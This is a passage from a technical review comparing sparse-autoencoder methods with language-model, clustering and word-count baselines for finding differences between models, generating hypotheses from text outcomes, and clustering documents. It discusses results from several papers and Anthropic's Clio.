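|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, language model | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 3.4 | 2.67 | 5.0 |
| Qwen, SAE | Gives counter-intuitive or potentially harmful advice, often too simply or confidently | 17.2% | 96.5% | 16.0 | 4.33 | 5.0 |
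| Qwen, language model | Gives much shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% | 73.0 | 1.67 | 4.0 |
| Gemma, language model | Gives much shorter, less detailed answers | 83.0% | 97.3% | 78.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Gemma, SAE | Gives shorter answers that run straight into an end-of-text marker | 32.7% | 96.3% | 30.3 | 1.67 | 3.67 |
| Gemini preview, language model | Uses tables to organise information | 11.4% | 96.5% | 10.6 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
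| Gemini preview, SAE | Uses more pipe and hyphen characters, as in table syntax | 9.2% | 95.7% | 8.4 | 1.0 | 1.33 |

Averaged over all hypotheses, the SAE and the language model had similar accuracy, frequency and interestingness. Mean accuracy was above 87% for both methods on the two fine-tuned models. It was lower on the Gemini versions, at 72.3% for the SAE and 63.4% for the language model. The SAE's hypotheses about Gemma also had a higher mean frequency, 61.4% against 48.4%, but there were only 15 of them. Neither method had a large and consistent lead, though the samples are too small to show that the two are equal.

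The two methods differed clearly only in abstraction, where the language-model method averaged between 3.8 and 4.3 across the settings and the SAE between 2.4 and 3.5. The judge also usually confirmed a larger share of the language-model method's hypotheses on the answers they came from.

The Gemini result is the easiest to trust because the researchers checked it by counting. Markdown tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's, while LaTeX equations appeared in 5.2% and 11.1%, respectively. Both methods found the tables, though one described their purpose and the other their punctuation. Only the SAE method explicitly reported more mathematical notation in the preview. The language-model method's closest finding was that the stable version lacked advanced formatting.

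On Qwen, only the language-model method reported that fine-tuning had made the answers much shorter, reducing the average from 495.8 tokens to 68.1. A language model can easily detect this difference when it compares the two answers side by side, but an SAE embedding has no obvious way to represent length, because it records only whether a latent was active somewhere in the answer. The SAE did detect shorter answers on Gemma, apparently through latents that respond near the end of a text.

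A difference in answer length can also produce spurious differences in the SAE comparison. A latent that fires at random on 0.2% of tokens in both models' answers would be active in about 13% of 68-token answers and 63% of 496-token answers. Length alone would cause this 50-point gap, and the latent could push one that reflects a real change out of the top 200. Comparing activations per token, or cutting all answers to the same length, would reduce this problem.

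The SAE method picked up traces of the financial training. One of its hypotheses was that the fine-tuned Qwen promotes aggressive, high-impact or rapid growth strategies, often in business or finance, though the hypothesis also mentioned pronouns that refer back to earlier subjects. Its frequency of 3.4% and accuracy of 82.4% correspond to 14 correct verdicts out of 17. That would be significant at the 5% level in a single test, but not after correcting for the 40 hypotheses the SAE method generated. The researchers could recognise the hypothesis as a useful clue because they knew how the model had been trained. An auditor without that knowledge would have had less reason to pick it out.

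The interestingness grades are harder to trust. The plain statement that a model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice got 2.67. The SAE's claim that the same model uses more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encourage harmful acts got 4.33, although the harmful advice is surely more important. The grading instructions reward specificity, which may explain the gap. A tie on this measure is therefore weak evidence that the two methods are equally useful.

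### The assumption that neither method found

Neither method discovered that the fine-tuned Gemma assumed its user was a woman. Both reported side effects of the fine-tuning instead, such as shorter and more repetitive answers. The fine-tuning had worked, because the model did show the assumption when the researchers asked questions like "What should I wear to a wedding?" They then checked whether the behaviour appeared in the WildChat answers.

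Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated only 57 of the 1,000 prompts as likely to bring out an assumption about the user's gender. The researchers drew 200 new answers to each of these 57 prompts from both the fine-tuned model and the original. Fewer than 7% of the answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the two models. A search through 19,855 WildChat prompts found 513 suitable ones, which gave the same result. The judge was unreliable here too. It counted the phrase "especially for women" in advice on what to pack for Morocco as an assumption about the user in one answer and as general advice in another.

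This failure is little evidence of how well SAEs or language models analyse text, because the texts barely contained the behaviour. Better prompts might have revealed it, and Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's activations plausibly would have. The choice of prompts limits any comparison of outputs. A later project, *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, gives the task to an auditing agent, a language model with tools that both looks for differences between two models and validates them. Such agents can usually follow up a suspicion by prompting the model under study themselves. The project cites the results of Kempf and colleagues as evidence that methods without access to a model's internals can be competitive.

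### Why the two papers disagree

The two papers disagree less than their headline results suggest. Jiang and colleagues found the SAE's clearest advantages when comparing one model with nine others, whereas Kempf and colleagues compared only pairs. On pairs, Jiang and colleagues also found similar verification rates and similar or slightly worse coverage for the SAE. The SAE's higher average frequency difference on pairs remains in dispute. Nobody has yet rerun the ten-model comparison with the improved baseline.

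Kempf and colleagues' baseline differs from the earlier one in ways that probably matter. In the earlier baseline, Jiang and colleagues forced all notes into ten clusters, so unrelated or even opposite observations could end up together. One resulting hypothesis was that LLaVA-Next's answers are either more complete and explanatory than the other model's or significantly less helpful and more incomplete. Kempf and colleagues used a clustering algorithm that doesn't need a fixed number of clusters. They also removed the models' names before clustering and restored them afterwards to see which model the notes in each cluster favoured. They dropped any cluster in which fewer than 65% of the notes favoured the same model, which should remove most self-contradictory hypotheses.

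They also changed the SAE method. Their reader model sees the prompt together with the answer, because "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?". This should help the SAE method. The method also writes 40 hypotheses instead of ten, to match the language-model method. This gives it more chances to find something but probably lowers its averages, because the additional hypotheses have to come from weaker differences.

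The metrics explain another part of the disagreement. The earlier paper's main score was the average frequency difference, measured on the same answers used to generate the hypotheses, which favours a short list of common habits. The later paper measures frequency and accuracy separately and uses new prompts. The papers also used different models and different prompt collections, though both collections consist of ordinary chat. Neither paper changed one element at a time, so it is unclear how much each change affected the scores. A useful next experiment would run the old and new baselines on the same answers and score both with the old and new metrics.

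Kempf and colleagues don't report token counts, so the cost advantage is not in dispute. Neither group included a null control (such as the same pipeline with a randomly initialised SAE) or a plain count of words and symbols. Such a count might well have found the preview's pipe characters or Gemini 2.5 Pro's "Of course!". Jiang and colleagues correctly note that term statistics can miss context, but several of the most striking differences in both papers need very little context to detect.

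### Comparing the models' predictions

A different approach is to compare the probabilities that two models assign to the next token. Kempf and colleagues tried this in an additional experiment. One model writes an answer, and both models then process it. At each position, the researchers calculate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and divide it by the combined uncertainty of the two models:

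score = KL / (H₁ + H₂)

H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the two distributions, which are high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. The division gives higher scores to positions where both models concentrate their probability on a few tokens but favour different ones. At the highest-scoring positions, each model continues the text 20 times, and a judge describes how the continuations differ.

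This method found real disagreements between the two Gemini versions, but they were mostly about formatting. For example, after the same opening to a mathematical answer, one version always put double dollar signs around the formula and the other always used single ones. These differences were even more superficial than the SAE's hypotheses. The method also needs access to the models' token probabilities, which not every provider offers.

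*Diff Mining* (2026) similarly compares a fine-tuned model with its base model, looking for tokens that fine-tuning has made more or less likely. It reports that these tokens reveal what the model was trained on, even when the model is processing unrelated text. If this holds up widely, it would help when ordinary prompts don't bring out the trained behaviour, though someone would still have to interpret the tokens.

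*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) uses an SAE trained partly on two language models' probabilities to find kinds of text that one model predicts better than the other. Each word in a corpus of about 80 million words becomes a vector of 770 numbers, made up of a 768-number embedding of the word in its context and the probability that each model gave it. The researchers scale up the two probabilities to make up 70% of the vector's magnitude, since they might otherwise have little effect on the SAE. An SAE with 3,000 latents learns to reconstruct these vectors. For each latent, the researchers collect up to 50 of the words that activate it most strongly, and keep the latent if one model is clearly better at predicting those words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labels the remaining latents, and the researchers check the labels by hand.

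The chat version of Llama 2 7B predicts text much worse overall than the base model, but it does better in some very specific contexts, such as exclamation marks after emotional statements and "were" after "if you". Of the 26 latents that separated the two models, 17 favoured the chat version. Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size predict text almost equally well overall, yet comparing them produced the largest number of distinct latents.

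Tjuatja and Neubig tested whether such differences also appear when the models write freely. They picked eight strings from the labels, such as tabs and commas, and counted them in 500 texts each from the 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2. Six of the eight differed significantly in the predicted direction, and three of those (tabs, "https" and commas) remain significant after a correction for eight tests. A seventh string, the "morrow" in the old spelling "to-morrow", didn't occur in the sample, but in 5,000 further texts from each model it appeared 20 times in Llama's texts and never in OLMo's.

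This is good evidence that the patterns are real, because it uses new text and simple counts, but it doesn't show that an SAE was needed to find them. Tjuatja and Neubig varied the SAE's settings and noted that retraining it from a different random start changed which latents they found, so separate runs might find partly different but correct sets. They did not run another method on the same vectors. Earlier work on finding the inputs where a model performs badly used k-means and other clustering methods. Tjuatja and Neubig preferred an SAE because it lets one word belong to several groups at once, whereas k-means assigns each word to a single cluster. That is a reasonable argument, but they could have tested it with little extra work by clustering the same 770 numbers.

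## Finding text features that predict an outcome

In model diffing, researchers look for features that predict which model wrote a text. They can also look for features that predict any other outcome recorded for each text, such as the clicks on a headline, the star rating of a review or a user's choice between two answers. Hypothesis generation is the task of describing these predictive features in words when nobody has specified them beforehand. A feature that predicts clicks may not cause them, so the results are hypotheses for further study.

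Peng and colleagues defend SAEs as discovery tools, and their example for this task is HypotheSAEs. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*.

### How HypotheSAEs works

1. An off-the-shelf OpenAI model turns each text into a dense embedding of 1,536 numbers.
2. The researchers train a TopK SAE on these embeddings.
3. A Lasso regression predicts the outcome y from the table of latent activations Z by minimising (1/N)‖y − Zβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁. The penalty sets most of the coefficients β to zero. The researchers choose λ so that the number of remaining latents equals the number of hypotheses they want, usually 20.
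4. GPT-4o writes three labels for each selected latent, from texts that activate it strongly and texts that activate it weakly. The researchers keep the label that best separates strong from weak activations on 200 texts.
5. GPT-4o-mini judges whether each label is true of each held-out text. A regression on all 20 sets of judgements then shows which hypotheses still predict the outcome after a Bonferroni correction.

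Unlike an SAE trained on a language model's token activations, such as the one Jiang and colleagues used, this SAE receives one vector per document, so there are no token values to combine. It has only 32 to 4,096 latents, learned from the dataset under study, and trains in minutes on one GPU. But a latent doesn't show which words activated it, can't represent information missing from the embedding, and isn't evidence of how a language model computes its answers. O'Neill, Ye and colleagues (2024) had already trained SAEs this way on embeddings of astrophysics and computer science abstracts in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*.

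Movva and colleagues justify labelling predictive latents with an inequality. Let Z be 1 when a latent is active and Ẑ be 1 when its label is true of the text. The separation score S is the gap in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with and without the feature. Then

S(Ẑ) ≥ S(Z) − δ, where δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0])

Precision and recall measure how well the latent and the label agree. Suppose the latent and the label each apply to 10% of texts, and precision and recall are both 0.9. Then δ is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, so if the latent has a separation of 0.30, the label has a separation of at least 0.19. If precision and recall are 0.8, that lower bound falls to 0.08. On the headline data, the strongest hypothesis had a separation of 0.26 and the others 0.16 or less, so the inequality guarantees little there and the held-out test is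 essential. The inequality also holds for any yes-or-no feature, including membership of a cluster or the presence of a word, so it gives no reason to prefer an SAE.

### The rivals and their budgets

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods:

- BERTopic, a topic model, clusters the same embeddings. A Lasso regression selects the predictive clusters, and GPT-4o labels them from sample documents and typical words.
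- NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome from the embeddings. A language model labels the network's units, and the method keeps a label only if it improves the prediction.
- HypoGeniC shows a language model labelled examples and asks for hypotheses. It then requests new ones based on the examples that the current list gets wrong.

The methods did not have equal budgets. NLParam and HypoGeniC were allowed up to about 50 times the cost and running time of HypotheSAEs, but because they judge every training text with a language model, they could still afford only 20,000 texts. That covered the whole training set for headlines but only part of it for reviews and speeches. The costs for the speeches, at prices from January 2025, were as follows:

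| Method | Speech excerpts used | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 114,000 | 18 | $1.29 |
| HypotheSAEs, one label per latent | 114,000 | 8 | $0.15 |
| BERTopic | 114,000 | 3 | $0.19 |
| NLParam | 20,000 | 905 | $69.92 |
| HypoGeniC | 20,000 | 575 | $11.02 |

Even with larger budgets, some methods were still at a disadvantage. HypoGeniC used GPT-4o-mini to write its hypotheses, while the other methods used the stronger GPT-4o. The researchers tuned the SAE's size and BERTopic's clusters for each dataset but left NLParam and HypoGeniC mostly at their default settings. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about what a current frontier model could propose after reading the same texts.

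### Known topics and real outcomes

In the first test, the researchers took Wikipedia articles and summaries of US bills that people had sorted into topics, and set the outcome to 1 for texts in any of the five (or 15) most common topics. Each method then had to recover those topics. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect match.

| Method | Wikipedia, 5 topics | Wikipedia, 15 topics | Bills, 5 topics |
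|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| BERTopic | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| NLParam | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

BERTopic came close, and on the bills its wording matched the true topics better (0.88 against 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1). The test suits both leading methods because listing the main topics of a collection, without looking at the outcome, already finds most of the answers.

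The real datasets are harder. One uses headlines from experiments in which the website Upworthy showed visitors different headlines for the same article, and the task is to predict which of two headlines got more clicks. The other tasks are to predict the star ratings of Yelp restaurant reviews and the party of speakers in the US Congress of 2005–07. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset. The table shows how many were significant and, in brackets, how well all 20 together predicted the outcome (AUC for headlines and speeches, R² for reviews).

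| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Significant, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 (0.69) | 15 (0.76) | 15 (0.70) | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 (0.66) | 11 (0.58) | 8 (0.65) | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 (0.62) | 12 (0.65) | 10 (0.64) | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 (0.65) | 12 (0.78) | 5 (0.68) | 20 |

HypotheSAEs found that headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks and that headlines with questions to the reader got fewer. All 15 of its significant headline hypotheses still predicted clicks after the researchers controlled for five hypotheses from an earlier study that had used language models on the same data.

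BERTopic probably did poorly on headlines because it assigns each text to a single topic, and both headlines in a pair are about the same article. The SAE can tag a headline with several features, including features of style.

A count of significant hypotheses can also overstate how many distinct patterns a method has found. With 10,000 held-out reviews, closely related hypotheses can each reach significance, and six of the 15 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs concern bad service or rude staff. HypoGeniC predicted ratings slightly better, but partly by using hypotheses that nearly restate the rating, such as disappointment with the overall dining experience.

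### What people prefer in chatbot answers

Developers train chatbots on human choices between pairs of answers, often without knowing what drives the choices. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to this problem in *What's in My Human Feedback?* They subtract one answer's embedding from the other's and train an SAE on the differences. The SAE has 32 latents, about four of which are active for any pair. A latent's sign shows which answer has more of the feature. They then label the latents and estimate how each one affects an answer's chance of being chosen, controlling for the answers' lengths.

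They analysed seven datasets. In LMArena, where users vote between anonymous chatbots, an answer that refused the request was 31 percentage points less likely to win, and the answer that beat it was often unsafe. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. The examples suggest that annotators disliked these answers because sustainability was irrelevant to the request, as when someone asked for outfit ideas and got advice on thrift shopping.

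Some Community Alignment annotators had explained their choices in writing. At least one of the four active latents matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for a control of four random inactive latents. The latents explained choices much better in some datasets than in others. On LMArena they predicted choices with an AUC of 0.70, close to the 0.72 of a fine-tuned reward model, a network trained to predict preferences. On HH-RLHF, an older dataset of preferences for helpful and harmless answers, the latents had an AUC of 0.59 and the reward model 0.79.

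The baseline was Inverse Constitutional AI (Findeis et al., 2025), which is designed to compress preference data into a short list of principles. A language model reads individual pairs and proposes principles, which the method then clusters and ranks. Each method produced ten hypotheses on each of five datasets, and 43 of the SAE's 50 were significant, compared with 28 of the baseline's. In a joint regression the counts were 34 and 21, though on one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, the baseline had eight and the SAE four. The baseline missed the LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers. But finding that preference did not require an SAE, since EvalTree, another method that prompts language models and clusters their output, also found many LMArena votes at odds with safety, as Movva and colleagues note.

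Embeddings probably don't encode whether an answer is correct, so the researchers excluded questions with objectively correct answers. An SAE on a language model's activations might capture correctness better. In *SparseRM* (2025), the top ten latents for preferences on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, include one labelled "WRONG, untrue remarks". *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) puts the SAE inside the reward model and sorts its latents by their correlation with human preferences. Such latents are evidence of what a model represents when it processes an answer, which may differ from what the annotators cared about.

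### Independent tests and a better selection step

A feature can predict an outcome for an uninteresting reason. In the HypotheSAEs results, the strongest sign of a Republican speaker was the procedural phrase "I ask unanimous consent". Republicans held the majority in both chambers at the time, so the phrase may reflect who ran the proceedings more than what the party believed.

Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) address this problem in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*. They keep the SAE and change the regression. The user names a background variable, such as the topic of a bill. They subtract the topic's average from each activation and each outcome, which compares health bills only with other health bills. They also give rare topics more weight, then run the Lasso as before.

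The test used two artificial sets of bills. The sets differed in many ways, but only differences within social policy counted as correct. A lower r makes social policy rarer in one of the sets. The table gives F1 scores for three hypotheses.

| Method | r = 0.5 | r = 0.35 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model given the topics | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary Lasso on SAE latents | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
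| Adjusted Lasso on SAE latents | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Random baseline | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

The ordinary Lasso, which is the selection step in HypotheSAEs, did no better than the random baseline once social policy became rare. The patterns it selected may still have been real, because the sets also differed on other subjects and it had no information about which differences the user wanted. The language model was given that information and still did worse than the adjusted Lasso. This is independent evidence for using regression to choose from a fixed list of features. But the same adjustment would work on word counts or clusters, so the improvement can't be credited to the SAE.

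In *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, the economist Carlson (2025) uses an SAE already trained on a language model's activations, because a few hundred survey answers are too few to train one. He tests all of its roughly 10,000 latents with a procedure that limits the chance of k or more false positives, and labels only those that pass. He reports that the method reproduced findings from earlier economics papers and added new ones. This supports the general approach, but he compares his results with those papers' published findings, not with the results of another automatic method on the same data.

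### PCA and word counts as controls

HypotheSAEs uses the SAE only to produce the input features for the regression. The closest control would replace these with simpler features and leave selection, labelling and testing unchanged.

*What's in My Human Feedback?* includes part of such a control. Movva and colleagues replaced the SAE with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most, and separately with the 32 embedding coordinates of highest variance. They labelled all features in the same way and measured fidelity, the correlation between a feature's values and a language model's judgements based on its label. The averages over seven datasets were:

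| Source of 32 features | Mean fidelity | Features with significant fidelity | Of these, distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.33 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| Raw embedding coordinates | 0.20 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| PCA | 0.13 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

The SAE clearly produced more features that a language model could label. But with 300 test pairs and a correction for 32 features, a correlation of only about 0.18 counts as significant. The scoring may also favour the SAE, because it uses only pairs for which a feature is not zero. For an SAE latent, those are the pairs where the feature stands out. A PCA component is almost never exactly zero, so its test includes many pairs in which it barely matters. Keeping only the four largest components for each pair would make the comparison fairer. This control also measured only the quality of the labels, not whether the labels from PCA or the raw coordinates predict preferences,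 which is the purpose of the method.

For word counts, the control would use Lasso to select 20 short phrases, have a language model write a label for each phrase from texts with and without it, and test the labels on held-out texts. Neither *What's in My Human Feedback?* nor *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* reports this experiment. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* does compare its results with 300 phrases that an earlier study had linked to the two parties in Congress. Counts of these phrases alone predicted a speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. Adding 33 significant SAE hypotheses raised the AUC to 0.74, and 28 of the 33 remained significant after controlling for the phrase counts.

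The hypotheses therefore contain information that this list of phrases lacks. Movva and colleagues point out that "oil companies" predicts a Democratic speaker without showing whether the speaker approves of them, whereas their method produced the hypothesis that the speaker criticises oil companies. But the phrases had no labelling step, and a language model that read ten speeches containing "oil companies" might well have written the same hypothesis.

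Word counts would probably recover the request for unanimous consent, the exclamation marks in enthusiastic reviews and the questions in headlines. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the method to look for cues that a text is AI-written, and word counts might also do well there. Counting punctuation would have found one such cue, the final full stop in the ChatGPT dataset. Word counts would have more trouble with headlines about embarrassing situations, which share few words. Embeddings can place such headlines close together, but this advantage comes from the embedding, so PCA and clustering can use it too.

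## Clustering documents by their embeddings

HypotheSAEs and its rivals need an outcome to predict, such as clicks or votes. When a collection of texts has no recorded outcome and no second collection to compare it with, researchers often sort the texts into groups and ask what the members of each group have in common. With dense embeddings, this takes four steps:

1. An embedding model turns each document into a vector.
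2. If the vectors are very long, another algorithm may compress them to a few dimensions.
3. A clustering algorithm groups vectors that lie close together.
4. A language model reads a sample from each cluster and gives the cluster a name.

The most common clustering algorithm is k-means. The user picks a number k, and the algorithm places k centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. It returns k clusters even if the data contain no natural groups, so a cluster alone is no evidence of a pattern. HDBSCAN instead forms clusters from dense regions of vectors. The user doesn't have to choose the number of clusters in advance, and the algorithm can leave isolated documents out as noise.

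### Why the clusters follow subject matter

BERTopic, which came second to HypotheSAEs at recovering known topics, is a widely used version of this procedure. Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, compresses the embeddings before clustering because in very long vectors a document's nearest and farthest neighbours are almost equally far away. HDBSCAN then finds the clusters. The original BERTopic describes them without a language model, by scoring each word t in each cluster c:

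W(t, c) = tf(t, c) × log(1 + A / tf(t))

Here tf(t, c) is the number of times word t appears in cluster c, tf(t) is its count across all clusters, and A is the average number of words per cluster. Suppose A is 10,000 and a word appears 100 times in one cluster. It scores 462 if it appears nowhere else, but 240 if it also appears 900 times in other clusters. The cluster's highest-scoring words become its description.

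Grootendorst assumes that documents on the same topic are semantically similar, and the method requires an embedding model fine-tuned for semantic similarity, which places texts with similar meanings close together. Two worked solutions about shopping are closer in meaning than a solution about shopping and one about trains that both begin with "First". The embedding may still encode style, but the distance between two embeddings adds up the differences in all coordinates, and most of those differences come from subject matter.

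Some information also seems hard to recover from a dense embedding. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which SAE latents were active in a chatbot's answer from the answer's dense embedding. The classifiers' success varied widely, even among equally common latents. A latent for religious ceremonies was among the easiest to predict, and one for references to web addresses was among the hardest.

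The rest of the BERTopic pipeline also favours topics. Grootendorst removed punctuation and very common words from two of the three test collections, which makes sense for topics but deletes much of the evidence of style. One of the main measures was coherence, which is high when a topic's top words tend to occur together. On newsgroup posts, BERTopic scored 0.166, compared with 0.058 for an older model based on word counts and 0.192 for another embedding method. Grootendorst calls such measures proxies for an essentially subjective judgement.

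### Clio clusters answers to a question

Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) is a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot Claude without employees having to read the conversations. It adds a step before embedding, in which a language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wants done. Clio then embeds and clusters these answers, called facets, instead of the conversations.

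The question asked about each conversation determines which conversations end up together. If the question is about the user's prompting style, a curt request for a recipe should land near a curt request for code, provided the answers mention only the curtness. k-means then groups the answers, often into thousands of clusters, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet names each cluster from a sample. Further clustering and prompting arrange the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a few dozen broad categories and move to narrower ones.

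Clio has led to discoveries without an SAE. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts that were writing search-engine spam with the free version of Claude, and then banned them. Tamkin and colleagues say that such coordinated misuse can't be seen in a single conversation. They also compared clusters across languages and found that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to concern elder care. This comparison is a form of dataset diffing that uses clusters instead of SAE latents.

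Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations about 20 known topics, and it assigned 94% of them to the right topic. But they supplied the 20 topics and had Clio match each of its small clusters to one of them, so the test shows only that the small clusters rarely mixed topics. Clio might not have come up with the same 20 topics on its own. When it had to form its own broad categories, most were sensible, but many questions about geopolitics ended up in a category for explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology. The 94% also applies only to topics, and accuracy on prompting style could be lower.

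Later steps in the pipeline can't recover anything that the initial summaries leave out. In a manual review of 200 conversations, 96% of the summaries were accurate. The main failure was that summaries of long conversations on several subjects omitted some of the user's requests.

### Changing the axis without rereading the texts

Clio has to process every conversation again for each new question. An instruction-tuned embedding model is meant to avoid this. It takes a text and a written instruction, for example to represent the text by its style of reasoning, and should then place texts with similar styles close together. Jiang and colleagues used one such model, Instructor-Large, as a baseline for SAE embeddings.

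Their own method changes the axis by discarding latents. They first reduce each SAE embedding to a list of its active latents. The similarity of two documents is the number of latents active in both, divided by the number active in at least one (the Jaccard similarity). In the toy example from the first section, documents A and B share one of three active latents, the one for dogs, so their similarity is 1/3. Keeping only the latent for dogs raises the similarity to 1, and keeping only the other two lowers it to 0.

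The user writes one or more key phrases, and the method keeps the latents whose labels have dense embeddings most similar to those of the phrases. Spectral clustering then treats the documents as a network and looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links to the rest. A language model names each cluster from its five most distinctive latents and five most central documents.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 960 synthetic news paragraphs that varied independently along four axes: topic (health, technology, sports or politics), sentiment (positive or negative), time frame (past, present or future) and style (factual or narrative). For each axis, a language model turned a one-sentence request into key phrases, and the method kept the 100 latents closest to each phrase. The filtered SAE embeddings could separate the paragraphs along each axis, whereas both baselines still grouped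 them by topic. SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model, also worked, though how well depended on the axis.

Neither the SAE nor the baselines recovered the known sentiment and emotion labels in a dataset of tweets, and Jiang and colleagues found no combination of key phrases and number of latents that worked. They point out that SAEs aren't trained to represent similarity. If an SAE has many latents for sadness and few for surprise, the clustering may separate kinds of sadness before it separates sadness from surprise. The synthetic paragraphs were probably also an easier test, because the prompts used to generate them specified each property.

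### Three ways to sort 1,000 mathematics solutions

The best-known example uses 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Jiang and colleagues kept the 500 SAE latents whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning" and gave Instructor-Large a matching instruction. The plain dense embedding could not use such an instruction.

| Embedding | Cluster | Accuracy | Conductance z-score |
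|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Time, distance and speed | 0.417 | −16.0 |
| Dense | Costs, purchases and change | 0.938 | −45.9 |
| Dense | Counting objects | 0.981 | −22.4 |
| Instruction-tuned | Time and duration | 0.515 | −15.0 |
| Instruction-tuned | Money | 0.978 | −40.1 |
| Instruction-tuned | Counting objects | 0.879 | −21.6 |
| SAE | Procedures with words like "First" and "Then" | 0.753 | −2.36 |
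| SAE | Explanations with connectors like "so" and "since" | 0.548 | −4.22 |
| SAE | Direct, sequential calculations | 0.731 | −4.26 |

Both baselines clustered the solutions by what the problems were about, while the SAE clustered them by how the solutions were written. A language model then assigned each solution to a cluster based only on the cluster descriptions. A cluster's accuracy is the share of its solutions that the model assigned back to it. Mean accuracy was 0.78 for the dense embedding, 0.79 for the instruction-tuned embedding and 0.68 for the SAE, compared with about 0.33 for random assignment.

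This score depends on both the cluster and its description, so a good cluster with a poor description can score low. A cluster also isn't penalised directly when its description attracts solutions from other clusters. A vague description could score 1 by attracting every solution, though the other clusters' scores would then fall. Jiang and colleagues told the model not to simply choose the most generic description.

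The conductance z-score measures novelty. Conductance treats the documents as a network in which similar documents have strong links. For a group S that makes up less than half of the network, its standard definition is

φ(S) = weight of links from S to documents outside it / total weight of links attached to documents in S

A tight, isolated group has a low conductance. The z-score compares the group with random ones:

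z = (φ(S) − average φ of random groups) / standard deviation of φ in random groups

If random groups have an average conductance of 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.01, a cluster with a conductance of 0.51 has a z-score of −16, and one with 0.64 has a z-score of −3. Jiang and colleagues calculated all the z-scores in the plain dense embedding space. A strongly negative score means that the cluster's members are already close together in that space. A score near zero means that they are about as close together as a random group of solutions.

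By this measure the SAE's clusters were new, and the instruction to Instructor-Large made little difference. But a random split of the solutions would also have z-scores near zero, so novelty is useful only if the clusters are also accurate. The SAE's accuracy of 0.68 is well above chance, which suggests that its clusters reflect a real difference in writing. They were less accurate than the topic clusters in this example.

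The SAE clusters are also new only in comparison with those from dense embeddings. The descriptions of two of the three include the words that define them: "First", "Then", "so" and "since". Counting a few dozen such words in each solution and clustering the counts might have produced much the same groups. A close control would keep the Jaccard similarity and spectral clustering but replace the latents with words.

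The user chose the axis by asking for reasoning style, so the SAE found only the particular styles. A fair comparison should give any other method the same hint.

### Results on other collections

Jiang and colleagues also clustered IMDb film descriptions by their full SAE embeddings, without naming an axis. Dense embeddings grouped the films roughly by genre, while SAE embeddings grouped the descriptions by how they were written. For example, one group started with "A" or "An", another started with "The story of", and a third named the main character first. This is closer to unprompted discovery, but counting opening words would find the first two groups. The paper reports identical accuracies and z-scores for the two methods, probably because of a copying error, so they can't show which grouping was more accurate.

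When Jiang and colleagues tried to cluster documents by how their characters are described, Instructor-Large again tended to group them by genre, while the SAE found groups such as heroes who battle a powerful antagonist. But average accuracy over five clusters was 0.40 for the SAE and 0.64 for Instructor-Large. The SAE's cluster about people who unite for a common purpose scored 0.17, below the 0.20 expected from guessing among five descriptions.

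On larger and more varied collections (chatbot prompts, chatbot answers and the Pile, a set of training texts), the SAE clusters were about as accurate as the dense ones, though their accuracy varied more. Among 50 SAE clusters of prompts, the one for film recommendations based on video games scored 1, and the one for simple questions about capital cities scored 0. SAE embeddings are therefore a reasonable basis for clustering. Their advantage over dense embeddings is that the user can choose the axis to cluster along, but other methods also allow this.

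### The missing facet baseline

Jiang and colleagues compared their clusters only with those from plain dense embeddings and from Instructor-Large, a 2022 model. In a separate text retrieval test, they used a newer Qwen embedding model that also accepts instructions. They did not run a facet baseline like Clio's, although their clustering baseline for model diffing works similarly.

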